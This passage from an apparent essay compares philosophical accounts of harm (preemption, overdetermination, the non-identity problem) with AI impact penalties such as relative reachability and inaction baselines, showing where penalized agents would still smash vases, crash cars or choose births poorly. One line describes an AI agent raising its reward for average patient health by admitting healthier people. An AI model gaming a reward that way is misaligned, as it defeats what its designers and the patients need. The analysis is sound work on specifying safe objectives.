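where L is the most expected cost that the designer will tolerate. The cost of a burn is the same whether or not the victim would otherwise have suffered something worse.

An objective with a threshold is still comparative if a baseline sets the threshold's level. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* sets the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value people would have obtained if nobody had deployed the agent. If they would have been miserable without the agent, an agent that leaves them that way is not below the line. The default utility in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* can work more like Harman's standard, because it is a level of well-being that an assessor chooses.

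The two broken arms show how hard it is to turn Harman's view into a constraint. An agent that must never injure anyone will let the woman drown. Suppose the designer instead gives each outcome a harm score, with 100 for a death and 5 for a broken arm, and sets a limit L on the score. If L is 10, the agent can carry out the rescue, but it can also break the sleeping woman's arm whenever this earns more reward. If L is 3, the sleeping woman is safe, but both options in the rescue exceed the limit, so the constraint gives the agent no guidance. No single value of L works for both cases. An agent that minimised the harm score first, and used reward only to break ties, would get both right. Nayebi's agent similarly ranks low impact above its task. But an agent that put avoiding harm first would also refuse any task that added even a tiny risk of injury.

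### Pain that a penalty doesn't count

Penalties on irreversibility or deviation don't resemble the non-comparative account, because they contain no notion of a bad state. Suppose a robot carries a box past a woman who has a migraine, without affecting her. She had the migraine when the robot started, and she would still have it if the robot had never acted or had skipped its latest action. Her pain therefore adds nothing to the penalty under any of the three baselines.

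On the non-comparative account, she is nevertheless suffering harm. The robot hasn't harmed her, though, because it didn't cause the migraine. An objective that assigned a penalty to every moment of pain, whatever its cause, would give the robot a reason to put down the box and fetch her some tablets. It would also have given Tong and colleagues' agent a reason to free the person from the water vat. If designers want the agent only to avoid causing harm, and not to relieve all the harm it finds, they have to add a causal condition.

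Suppose the robot's grip hurts a patient for one time step, and the pain then passes by itself. Harman's list includes pain, so the robot has harmed the patient, if only slightly. In a world with just two states, "in pain" and "not in pain", the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero, because the robot has closed off no options. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty at that step is (1 − 0.99)/2 = 0.005, because the painless state is one step away. The penalty would be the same if a lamp went out for one step. In a world that contained only a vase, breaking it would incur a penalty of 0.5, a hundred times the penalty for hurting the patient. More intense pain would not change the penalty, because the formula depends only on how quickly the robot can get back to the painless state.

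To correct this, designers would have to supply a list or measure of bad states. They would also have to decide whose states count, how the agent can detect them, where each threshold lies and how much worse one bad state is than another. General penalties were meant to avoid this work, because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong.

The worry is less serious for a list like Harman's than for a list of forbidden acts. A robot could injure someone in countless ways, such as shorting a socket, flooding a floor or dropping a crate, but the results fall under a few headings such as pain, disability and death. The designer doesn't have to foresee the accident, as long as the agent can predict its effect on people. Harman's six items would therefore give the agent a reason not to burn, crush or infect anyone, even in a way nobody had imagined, but they wouldn't give it a reason to avoid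 emptying the lottery winner's bank account.

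## Does an act harm if the loss was coming anyway?

In an example from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. On the non-comparative account, the heart attack harmed him because it caused his death. On the counterfactual comparative account, it seems not to have harmed him, because without it he would have died at almost the same moment. Bradley finds that verdict hard to believe, and considers such cases and the omission problem the most serious difficulties for the counterfactual account.

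This is preemption, in which one cause produces a loss that a second cause would otherwise have produced. The second cause can also be a person. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs whatever Alice did, so the account finds no harm in her theft. Eve took nothing, so the account implies that nobody harmed Bob, even though his clubs were stolen. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives a military version, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake when rebels camped nearby were about to kill everyone in it.

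The account can still allow for a slight harm, since Batman lost a millisecond of life. Hanna adds that the heart attack also harmed him if it hurt more than the cannonball would have. But these harms are trivial compared with death. On the temporal account, by contrast, the theft counts as a harm, since Bob had clubs before it and has none afterwards.

### A vase near the end of the belt

A penalty with an inaction baseline compares outcomes in the same way, so it should penalize an agent less for destroying something that would have been lost anyway. The conveyor-belt world shows how much less. A vase will fall off the end of the belt and break in m steps unless the agent lifts it off, and the agent smashes it instead. Suppose the penalty combines undiscounted relative reachability with the stepwise inaction baseline and inaction rollouts. The rollouts weight the comparison k steps ahead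 by (1 − γ)γᵏ.

Let D be the penalty for smashing a vase that stood safely on a table. In the baseline future that vase stays whole for good, so every later step adds to the penalty. The vase on the belt stays whole for only m steps in the baseline future. After that it lies broken in both futures, and the comparison finds no difference. The penalty for smashing it is therefore

D · (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵐ⁻¹) = D · (1 − γᵐ)

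With γ at 0.99, the penalty shrinks as the vase approaches the edge:

| Steps until the vase would have fallen | Penalty, as a share of the penalty for a safe vase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Suppose the agent loses 5 points for smashing a safe vase and gains 1 point for taking the short way across the room. The agent will walk around a vase on a table, but if the vase is on a belt and 22 steps or fewer from the end, the agent will smash it to avoid the detour.

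The rollouts produce this discount. Without them, the stepwise baseline covers only the immediate effect of the latest action, so the penalty for smashing the vase is the full D however close it is to the edge, as long as the agent could still have lifted it off. Designers added rollouts to penalize an agent for dropping a vase from a high building, but rollouts also leave only a small penalty for smashing a vase that is about to fall. In the variant that compares the two futures at a single later step, the penalty is D if that step comes before the fall and zero if it comes after.

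The plain inaction baseline reduces the penalty by the same proportion without rollouts. The agent incurs D at every step until the vase would have fallen, and nothing from then on. If it discounts later penalties by γ, the total is again 1 − γᵐ times the total for a safe vase. With the starting-state baseline, the penalty never stops, because the vase was whole when the agent began. But an agent that stood by would also incur that penalty once the vase fell, so smashing the vase adds only the penalties from the first m steps. Unlike the others, the starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to rescue the vase, and smashing it adds the full penalty compared with rescuing it.

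Whether the discount is a mistake depends on the theory of harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, the owner lost only m steps of having a vase, so the penalty is about the right size. Anyone who shares Bradley's view of the heart attack will think the penalty is far too small. The disagreement matters more when the victim is a person. A robot that killed a man one step before an avalanche reached him would incur 1% of the penalty for killing someone who was safe.

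The discount is total in cases of overdetermination, where two causes operate at once and either would have been enough. Hanna's example is a man hit at the same instant by two bullets, either of which would have killed him. The same problem arises if two robots, each with its own inaction-baseline penalty, strike a vase at the same moment with blows that would each have broken it. Each robot's baseline includes the other's blow, so the vase breaks in both baselines and neither robot is penalized.

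### Harm in one respect, and harm by several events together

Hanna accepts that the heart attack did Batman no overall harm, but says it harmed him in one respect. Bradley grants that this reply has some plausibility, because if Batman had known he was about to die either way, he would have had no reason to care which event killed him, apart from the pain.

If the heart attack was painless, it is harder to say in which respect it harmed Batman. Hanna starts from Bradley's earlier proposal that an event harms someone in one respect if it is bad for her in itself, causes something that is bad for her in itself, or prevents something good. The heart attack did not prevent the rest of Batman's life, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Hanna therefore adds that an event can also qualify by belonging to a group of events that together meet one of these conditions. The heart attack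 and the cannonball form such a group, because Batman would have gone on living if neither had happened.

Hanna takes this addition from Neil Feit's theory of plural harm. On that theory, several events together harm someone if she would have been better off had none of them occurred. They must also be the smallest group of events for which this is true, which excludes unrelated events such as a man dancing in the next street. The theory explains how Batman can be a victim even though neither event by itself harmed him overall. It also fits the case of the two robots, which together destroyed a vase that would otherwise have survived.

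The theory needs a second event, but often there isn't one. In a case devised by Norcross, Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher called Phil for doing something that offended him. Without the techniques he learned in anger management, Knight would have torn Phil's arms off. The dismemberment never happens, so it can't belong to any group of events. Feit uses Knight's rage as the second event instead. But if the rage explains why Knight attacked Phil at all, removing the rage alone would have left Phil unhurt. The smallest group would then contain only the rage, leaving out the choking as well as the man dancing in the next street. *Plural harm* also gives general reasons to doubt that an appeal to plural harm can solve either preemption or overdetermination.

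### Comparing with doing nothing

The Knight case is harder for the counterfactual comparative account than the Batman case, because Knight himself would have caused the worse outcome. The account implies that he benefited Phil by choking him. Bradley objects that people could then make their violent acts beneficial by becoming so enraged that they would otherwise do something much worse.

Hanna agrees that the account goes wrong here, provided that Knight was in control of himself. If choking Phil was the only way Knight could stop himself from dismembering him, Hanna thinks it did benefit Phil. For free acts, he instead compares what happened with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of that type. Two acts are of the same type if they come from the same fundamental intention. Choking Phil and dismembering him are both attempts to hurt him, so the relevant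 world is one in which Knight doesn't try to hurt Phil at all.

Immerman objects in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that the alternative might come from a different intention and still be worse. Suppose Knight has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he hadn't set out to hurt Phil, he would have hit him with the bat to help him, and Phil would have suffered more. Hanna's rule then implies that the choking did no harm. Immerman's own rule, which doesn't mention intentions, is that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have been unhurt, so the choking counts as harm.

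Immerman's account is very nearly an inaction baseline, with well-being in place of the agent's options. Immerman gives separate verdicts on single acts and whole courses of conduct, much as the stepwise and plain inaction baselines do. If Batman gives Robin the golf clubs and then takes them back, his conduct as a whole did not harm Robin, but taking the clubs back did. The penalties also share the account's main advantage, which is that an agent can't reduce its penalty by being disposed to do something worse, because the baseline contains only the no-op. The no-op also handles the case of a gangster who shoots his enemy while stepping on a detonator, since it removes both the bullet and the bomb.

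Immerman's account and the no-op baseline differ over what counts as doing nothing. Immerman leaves the idea intuitive, so doing nothing to a passenger could mean driving on without spilling coffee on her, whereas the no-op for a car is to stop steering. Even on the intuitive reading, supposing that the agent did nothing can remove more than the act being judged. Johansson and Risberg imagine that Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, because there would have been no kick. Immerman's account therefore implies that the song harmed him. If the kick were softer and the song lovelier, Brian would have been worse off had Alexander done nothing, and the account would imply that the kick did no harm.

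They consider several repairs, including one that compares a world in which the agent performs only the act in question with a world in which the agent does nothing. This repair gives the right verdicts on the kick and the song. It fails when someone injects two chemicals that cause great pleasure together but great pain separately, because it counts both injections as harmful although the patient feels only pleasure. A penalty on a two-armed robot would have the same problem if it assessed each arm's movement separately. Penalizing the robot's combined action at each step would avoid the problem, but the robot couldn't learn from that penalty which arm did the damage.

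Immerman's rule doesn't help when the second cause comes from outside. In his example, he and Rivaille belong to rival mafia organisations that both want a politician dead. Immerman kills the politician, knowing that Rivaille will do it if he doesn't. His account implies that the killing did the politician no harm.

Immerman defends the verdict with a case in which he pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car and, without realising it, into the path of another. She dies, as she would have done anyway, and he thinks he has neither harmed nor benefited her. He also thinks that if a killer is about to shoot someone and you kill the victim in a slightly less painful way, you do the victim no harm. He argues that it would then be odd to say that killing the victim in exactly the killer's way does enormous harm.

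Johansson and Risberg once offered similar cases as counterexamples to Immerman. In one, Phil asks Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him instead of giving him the right directions. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have walked into the wrong building, where Knight's brother would have choked him. They now concede that one could defend the view that Knight doesn't harm Phil, because a process independent of Knight was already leading to the same result. This concession gives designers some support for treating an outside threat differently from the agent's own worse alternatives, as an inaction baseline does. The practical worry remains, because an agent that expects someone else to kill a politician would need only a very small reward to do it first.

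Immerman also suggests looking at what several people did together. In his example, one killer drugs a witness so that the other can stab him painlessly. Each act spares the witness pain he would have suffered without it, but if neither killer had done anything, he would have lived. Immerman concludes that the set of acts was harmful, and leaves open how much of the harm belongs to each act. Anyone designing a penalty for the two robots would have to decide how to divide it. The penalties add up to twice the loss if each robot incurs the full D, but if robots share it, each of ten robots that break a vase together incurs only a tenth.

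### Which alternatives count?

Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* keeps the counterfactual comparison but limits which acts it directly applies to. In his example, Jill punches a film star called Jack out of jealousy, disfiguring him and ruining his career. She could easily have left him alone, but if she hadn't punched him, she would have shot him dead. The standard account compares punching Jack with not punching him, which here means shooting him. Thieme thinks these are the wrong alternatives to compare.

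Thieme finds the right pair by dividing all the lives Jack might have had, depending on what Jill did, into two groups. One group contains the lives that resemble the best of them more than the worst, and the other contains the rest. Resemblance depends on how well the lives go overall and on how they rise and fall. A life with the punch and a life with the shooting both contain a steep decline, so Thieme groups them together, opposite the life in which Jill leaves Jack alone. He then compares attacking Jack in either way with not attacking him. Jack would have been better off without any attack, so attacking him was harmful, and the punch was harmful as a way of attacking him.

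This gives a natural answer about Jill, but the division depends on options that nobody takes. In another of Thieme's cases, a fund manager called Claire can hold her investments and keep her high standard of living, or she can buy shares in one of three companies. Company X would cost her a little, and the other two would ruin her. Thieme judges that buying X benefits her, because her life remains much more like the best available than the worst. But if holding and buying X had been her only options, his account would imply that buying X harmed her, since the best and worst available lives always fall on opposite sides of the division. Her loss counts as a benefit only because she could have chosen one of the ruinous companies. This is uncomfortably like the original complaint about Knight, whose choking counted as a benefit because of a dismemberment that never happened.

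Thieme's account covers only the acts of a single agent, so it doesn't yet apply to Batman's heart or to Alice and Eve. In *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, Thieme (2025) has since argued that such cases raise a further challenge that no version of the counterfactual account can answer. The argument relies on grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another.

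Johansson and Risberg had reached a similar conclusion about the earlier repairs. In a passage that Immerman quotes, they say that preemption seems to return systematically however philosophers modify the account, which suggests abandoning it. They have since proposed to analyse harm as a negative influence on well-being. Eli Pitcovski has tried to analyse it in terms of whether an event explains why some state does not obtain. In *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm*, Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024) ask whether that state must be one that would have obtained without the event, and they find problems with either answer. If it must, preemption plainly returns, because Batman would not have been alive without the heart attack.

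### Holding the second cause fixed

Preemption was a problem for theories of causation before it was one for theories of harm. The simple counterfactual test gives the clearly false result that Batman's heart attack did not cause his death, since he would have died without it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a more careful test that Halpern had developed. Under this test, we consider what would have happened without the event if some other facts had stayed as they actually were.

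To apply it, they split Batman's death into steps. The heart attack stops his heart. The cannonball kills him only if it hits him while his heart is still beating. He dies if either the heart attack or the cannonball kills him. The cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead when it hit. If the heart attack is removed but the fact that the cannonball did not kill him is kept, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

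Their definition of harm adds well-being to this test. Let o be the actual outcome, u(o) how good it is for the person, and d the default level of well-being. An event harms her if there is some alternative to it for which H1 and H2 hold, and it strictly harms her if H3 holds as well:

- H1: u(o) < d, so she ends up below the default.
- H2: the event, rather than the alternative, caused o rather than some better outcome o′, so u(o) < u(o′).
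- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome the alternative would really have led to, with nothing held fixed.

If the default for Batman is being alive, H1 holds because he is dead, and H2 holds because the heart attack caused his death. H3 also holds, because without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, and that outcome is no worse than the actual one. The heart attack therefore strictly harmed him.

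H3 makes a difference when the second cause would have done more damage. An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. Its designers assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him much more severely. An outcome without injury has a value of 1, the injury from the fence 0.5 and the worse crash 0. The default is 1.

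H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 also holds. If we remove the swerve but keep the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1. H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have led to 0. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

Bob disagrees. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again without injury. If the model includes alerting him as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't determine which model is correct, but it shows what the two sides disagree about. Similarly, whether the drowning woman's rescuer harmed her by breaking her arm depends partly on whether the model includes a way to pull her out with her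 arm intact.

Holding facts fixed can also produce doubtful verdicts. Beckers and colleagues discuss someone who has to choose which of two children will live and saves the first. If we hold the first child's survival fixed and imagine that she had chosen the second, both children live. Since losing only one child is equally bad for her whichever child it is, the definition implies that her choice strictly harmed her, even though she could not have saved both. In the Batman case, the test also involves a combination of events that the cannonball would have ruled out, but the result agrees with what most people already believe.

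### Counting only some of the effects

Richens and colleagues reach many of the same verdicts with a different method. Alice's theft both takes Bob's clubs and stops Eve from taking them. To separate such effects, they define path-specific harm, which counts only the effects that operate through chosen causal paths. The formula has the same form as their basic one, but the probabilities of the alternative outcomes come from an altered model, in which the default action operates only along the chosen paths and everything off those paths stays as it actually was. If the chosen path is the direct one from Alice to the clubs, then in the altered model Alice steals nothing, and Eve still steals nothing, as in the actual case. Bob keeps his clubs, so the direct harm is 1. The total harm, which includes every path, is still zero.

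The change also affects the comparison between the two medical treatments. The basic formula puts the expected harm of treatment 2 at 0.1 because it leaves out the 10 patients in every 100 who are killed by the drug but would otherwise have died of the disease. If the model separates death by drug from death by disease, we can hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill these patients. All 20 deaths from the drug then count, and the direct harm is 0.2. Treatment 1 still causes no harm, because every patient who dies on it dies of the disease.

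Richens and colleagues also describe two cases of preventing something worse. In one, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which stops Eve from stealing both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him, while some philosophers deny that she harmed him by shooting him. But the two cases have the same causal model, with three outcomes ranked in the same order for Bob. The table below applies both definitions to all these examples. It gives the best outcome a value of 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0, takes the best outcome as the default level, and compares each event with its absence.

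| Case | Direct harm | Total harm | Definition of Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack just before the cannonball | 1 | 0 | Strict harm |
| Alice steals the clubs just before Eve would | 1 | 0 | Strict harm |
| The car hits the fence and avoids a worse crash | 0.5 | 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Alice steals $1 and prevents a theft of $2 | 0.5 | 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |
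| Alice shoots Bob and prevents his torture | 0.5 | 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |

The theft of $1 and the shooting get the same result in every column. A defender of either definition could say that Alice harms Bob in both cases but only the shooting is justified. The difference would then depend on a judgement about reasons and intentions, not on the theory of harm. That seems right to me about the shooting, but it makes the definition less useful for deciding what an agent should do.

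Beckers and colleagues point out that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths. With the right choice, path-specific harm can give the same answers as the test that holds facts fixed, but someone who already knows which answer she wants can choose the paths to get it. Beckers and colleagues' own test doesn't require this choice, because one suitable set of facts is enough. They accept that the modeller still has to choose the variables, the available options and the default, and that reasonable people will choose differently.

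Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition attributes harm to harmless actions. They also object that it is too hard to compute except in small models, and that it can't handle their own model of drug doses, in which doses and outcomes vary continuously. Searching every set of facts that one might hold fixed does quickly require a lot of computation, since 30 yes-or-no variables have about a billion subsets. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but expect models for questions of harm to contain only a few variables. That is plausible for a court deciding about one accident, but much less so for a robot that has to evaluate every possible action at every step.

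### What a penalty would need

A penalty that copied either solution would have to depend on how an outcome came about as well as on the outcome itself. Relative reachability compares two states, so it can't distinguish a vase that fell from one that the agent smashed. The agent would need a causal model in which the fall and the blow are separate events. It could then simulate the baseline without the blow, and also without the fall because the vase never actually fell. The vase would stay whole at every step of this baseline, so the penalty would be D however close the vase was to the edge.

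The same method doesn't work for the two robots. Both blows actually landed, so if we remove one and hold the other fixed, the vase still breaks. Under Halpern's test, the blows are a cause only together. The penalty would have to cover an agent's part in a joint cause, which brings back the problem of dividing the loss.

A worse problem arises when the agent has to act to prevent harm. Suppose the autonomous car has a penalty for direct harm, with doing nothing as the default. Steering into the fence incurs a penalty proportional to 0.5, while doing nothing incurs no penalty because it is the default action. Unless some other part of its objective counts against the crash, the car will drive straight into the stationary vehicle.

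A designer could prevent this by adding H3 and cancelling the penalty whenever the alternative would really have led to something worse. The car could then use the fence, but the penalty would have the sudden jump that Immerman found strange. A robot that killed someone in exactly the way a murderer was about to would incur the full penalty for a death, but no penalty if it made the death very slightly less painful.

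## Can an act harm someone who would not otherwise have existed?

Batman, Bob and the politician would have existed whatever anyone did to them, so we can ask how well off they would otherwise have been. The same is true of many people who aren't alive yet. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt. The counterfactual comparative account and the temporal account can both count leaving the glass as harming the child.

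Some acts also affect who will be born. Every person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so Parfit claims that you would never have existed if your parents hadn't conceived you within a month of when they did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split second's delay would probably have let a different sperm reach the egg.

### A young mother and a depleted world

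In one of Parfit's cases, a 14-year-old girl chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start that affects his whole life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. The child she has could never have had that better start, because he would not have existed if she had waited. This is a problem for the objection people may make that having a baby now would be worse for her child.

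In the second case, Depletion, a community can either use up certain resources or conserve them. Using them up would make life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The choice would affect whom people marry and when they conceive, and Parfit thinks that after a century or two, nobody alive would have been born whichever policy was chosen. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. The people who live after the resources run out have worse lives than the people who would have lived under conservation, but their lives are worth living, and conservation would not have given them better ones.

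Parfit believes there is an objection to both choices. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of identifying the objection when the choice is not worse for the people it seems to wrong.

On the counterfactual comparative account, the girl harms her child only if he would have been better off had she not conceived him. Some philosophers think that a person who never exists has no level of well-being, in which case he could not have been better off. Others count never existing as zero, and a life worth living as above zero. If the child's lifetime well-being is 40, the formula for harm from Richens and colleagues then gives max(0, 0 − 40) = 0. If his life were not worth living, with a well-being of −50, the formula would give a harm of 50. The philosopher David Heyd rejects all comparisons with never existing, and so denies that conceiving a child can harm him, however miserable his life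 is.

The temporal account has the same implication for a simpler reason. The child had no level of well-being before his mother conceived him, so his conception can't have lowered it. The people in Depletion likewise have a low quality of life from the start. But the implication changes if the policy's bad effects begin partway through someone's life. Suppose an energy policy affects who is born and also causes an accident two centuries later. Someone who lived well until the accident injured her is worse off than before, so the policy can count as harming her under the temporal account, even though she owes her existence to it. It could not count as harming her under that account if she had been born with the same injury.

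Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, discusses a similar choice. Wilma can conceive a blind child, Pebbles, now, or take a daily pill for two months and then conceive a sighted child, Rocks. She conceives Pebbles, whose life is worth living. The argument that she does nothing wrong has five premises:

1. Conceiving Pebbles does not make Pebbles worse off than she would otherwise have been.
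2. An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than she would otherwise have been.
3. Wilma's act harms nobody else.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
5. An act that wrongs nobody is not wrong.

Anyone who thinks that Wilma acted wrongly has to reject at least one of these premises.

### Rejecting the link between harm and being worse off

Harman and Shiffrin reject the second premise because, on a non-comparative account, causing someone to be in a bad state is enough to harm them. A child's good life might then outweigh the harm of a painful illness, but the illness would still be a harm.

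But every life contains some pain, so the girl would also have caused bad states if she had waited. Harman therefore has to explain why the good in the first child's life doesn't justify the pain in it. She answers that the girl could have provided a similar benefit to another child without causing as much harm. That answer doesn't apply when the only alternative is to have no child.

Parfit's milder version of Depletion, which he calls Lesser Depletion, raises a more serious difficulty for the non-comparative account. In this version, people living after the first two centuries are much better off than we are now, though not nearly as well off as other people would have been under conservation. Nobody need be in pain or below any ordinary threshold, so Harman's list gives no reason to object. The account can explain why it is wrong to create people who suffer, but not why it is wrong to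 choose a good future over a much better one.

In *A Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, Gardner (2015) still uses a comparison to identify harm but changes what is compared. In her example of two mothers, Alice takes a drug during pregnancy that gives her son Alex poor health. Barbara screens embryos for a gene that causes poor health, implants one that has it, and gives birth to Billy. Billy suffers exactly as Alex does, but only Alex could have been healthy if his mother had acted differently.

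On Gardner's account, an event harms someone if it causes a state that is a harm for her. A state is a harm if it concerns a respect in which her life can go better or worse, and she would be better off in that respect if she existed without it. If Billy existed without poor health, it would be because he had received gene therapy after birth, and he would be better off. His poor health is therefore a harm, and Barbara caused it. Gardner thinks we already reason this way about diseases such as cystic fibrosis. We compare a patient's life with the life she would have without the disease, and we don't ask whether her parents could have conceived her without it.

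This test also seems to cover Lesser Depletion, since the later people would be better off if they existed and still had the resources. But the test implies that harm is almost everywhere. Boonin's example is Mort, who is mortal and would be better off immortal. Gardner's account implies that Mort's parents harmed him by conceiving him, and that everyone else's parents harmed them in the same way.

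Gardner had already accepted that lacking wings or being unable to live to 200 might be harms for most of us. She argues that the reason against causing a harm is weaker the more the world would have to change for the victim to escape it. On this view, there is almost no reason against conceiving a mortal child, and less reason against Barbara's choice than against Alice's. In *David Boonin on the Non-Identity Argument* (2019), Gardner also argues that Boonin's objections to earlier harm-based solutions don't affect hers.

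Boonin's second case is a problem for this principle. Any child Betty conceives will be incurably blind, and she slightly prefers having a child to having none. Her son's blindness is just as hard to escape as Pebbles's, so on Gardner's account the reason against conceiving him is just as strong. Yet Betty's choice seems much easier to defend than Wilma's, because Wilma could have had a sighted child by waiting two months. Gardner's comparison leaves out that sighted child, although most people would fault Wilma because she could have had him instead.

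Thomas Bontly tries to find the harm in what the choice causes, comparing both the choice and its effect with alternatives. Carlson and Johansson (2019), in *Bontly on Harm and the Non-Identity Problem*, explain his account with Parfit's choice between two energy policies, Risky and Safe. A community chooses Risky, which leads to a catastrophe two hundred years later. One of the victims, Mike, would never have existed under Safe. According to Bontly, choosing Risky rather than Safe caused the catastrophe rather than no catastrophe, and Mike would have been better off without the catastrophe, so the choice harmed him.

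Bontly also has to show that the choice didn't benefit Mike more than it harmed him, since Mike had a good job, a happy marriage and a sailboat. He argues that Risky did not cause Mike to have a sailboat rather than a life without one, because under Safe he would have had no life at all. Carlson and Johansson reply that Bontly treats the harm and the benefit differently. Risky also didn't cause the catastrophe rather than a life for Mike without it. If Bontly can contrast the catastrophe simply with its absence, he must also allow Mike's owning a sailboat to be contrasted simply with its absence. Mike would have been worse off without the boat, so the choice benefited him in that respect. The same reasoning applies to everything good in his life, and because his life was worth living, Bontly's account implies that choosing Risky benefited him overall.

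This objection seems decisive against Bontly's argument. Choosing Risky brought about everything in Mike's life, and the argument works only if we count the bad parts as effects of the choice and leave out the good ones.

### Doing without a victim

Parfit looks for an objection that doesn't require a victim. Under his principle Q, if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Suppose the girl's child has a lifetime well-being of 40, and the child she could have had later would have had 70. Q implies that it would have been better if she had waited.

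The principle also implies that it would have been better if another child had existed instead of the actual one. Parfit recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and he thought it outrageous to suggest that his birth had been a mistake. Parfit accepts the implication but argues that it doesn't mean the man's existence is bad, or that his mother ought to regret having him.

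Parfit uses a choice between two medical programmes to ask whether it matters that a bad effect has no victim. The first would test pregnant women for a treatable condition that disables the child, and would cure 1,000 children a year. The second would test women before they conceive, and advise those with an untreatable but temporary condition to wait two months. Each year, 1,000 healthy children would then be born instead of 1,000 different children with the same disability. There is money for only one programme. On the counterfactual comparative account, cancelling the first would make 1,000 children a year worse off than they would otherwise have been, while cancelling the second would make no child worse off. Parfit still thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile, because either would prevent the same number of disabilities. Under Gardner's principle, a harm matters less when the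 victim could not easily have escaped it, which favours the first programme.

If Parfit is right, a measure of harm could be accurate and still miss something just as important as harm. But Q applies only when the number of people is the same. One way to extend it is to add up everyone's well-being. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this can imply that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Using the average instead implies that it would be wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else were even happier. Parfit used the name "Theory X" for a principle that would solve the non-identity problem without such results, but he had not found one. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), he proposed that an outcome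 can be better because it benefits people more in total or because it benefits each person more, which leaves open how to weigh total benefits against benefits to each person.

Another response holds that there is a victim but identifies her by description. "The girl's child" can mean whichever child she has, and in that sense her child is worse off because she didn't wait. Parfit compares this to praising a general for always making his side win, when he does it by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Caspar Hare defends the approach with the case of Tess, who introduces road safety rules. Accidents become less severe, but they happen to different people. Jill suffers a minor injury that she would otherwise have avoided, while Jack avoids a worse one. On Hare's view, Tess has still made things better for "the accident victim", whoever that turns out to be.

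Boonin objects that, by the same reasoning, a doctor opening a new practice should choose healthy patients, because this would make "my patients" better off. An AI agent rewarded for the average health of the patients on a ward could likewise increase its reward by admitting healthier people.

Boonin accepts that Wilma did nothing wrong. He thinks people judge otherwise out of habit, because when something we did gives people a low quality of life, it has usually made them worse off, and we assume the same in the unusual cases where it is false. But many philosophers who understand the difference still think choosing depletion would be wrong. Boonin's view is also hard to accept in Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who take $50,000 to conceive a child and hand him over as a slave. The child would not have existed without the contract, and his life is worth living, so if nobody else is affected,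 Boonin's reasoning implies that the couple do nothing wrong.

### The penalty for a birth

Suppose an artificial agent runs a fertility clinic and can implant embryo A, embryo B or neither. The world has three possible states: no child, child A and child B. Neither birth can be reversed, and if the agent does nothing, no child will be born.

The agent can reach all three states from the state with no child. Once A is born, the agent can reach only the state with A. It has lost access to two of the three states, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 2/3. The penalty is also 2/3 for B, and zero for implanting neither. These penalties are the same under the starting-state and stepwise inaction baselines. The table compares them with the other measures, counting never existing as zero.

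| What the agent does | Penalty | Harm to the child on the counterfactual account | Change in total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implants neither embryo | 0 | None | 0 |
| Implants A, whose life would score 40 | 2/3 | 0 | 40 |
| Implants B, whose life would score 70 | 2/3 | 0 | 70 |
| Implants A, if A's life would score −50 | 2/3 | 50 | −50 |

The penalty gives the agent no reason to choose B over A. The penalty is also the same for a life of misery, the only case here that counts as harm on the counterfactual account. An attainable utility penalty with random auxiliary rewards wouldn't reliably help, because any difference between A and B would depend on which rewards the designer drew.

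The penalty can differ between the two choices because of their timing, but that is the wrong reason to prefer one. Suppose A can be conceived only now and B only later, as with the 14-year-old girl. Conceiving A rules out both remaining childless and having B. If the agent waits, the chance to have A disappears anyway, so conceiving B rules out only remaining childless. The penalty for B is then half the penalty for A. This favours waiting, as Parfit does, but it would favour waiting just as much if the later child would have the worse life.

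### The penalty for depletion

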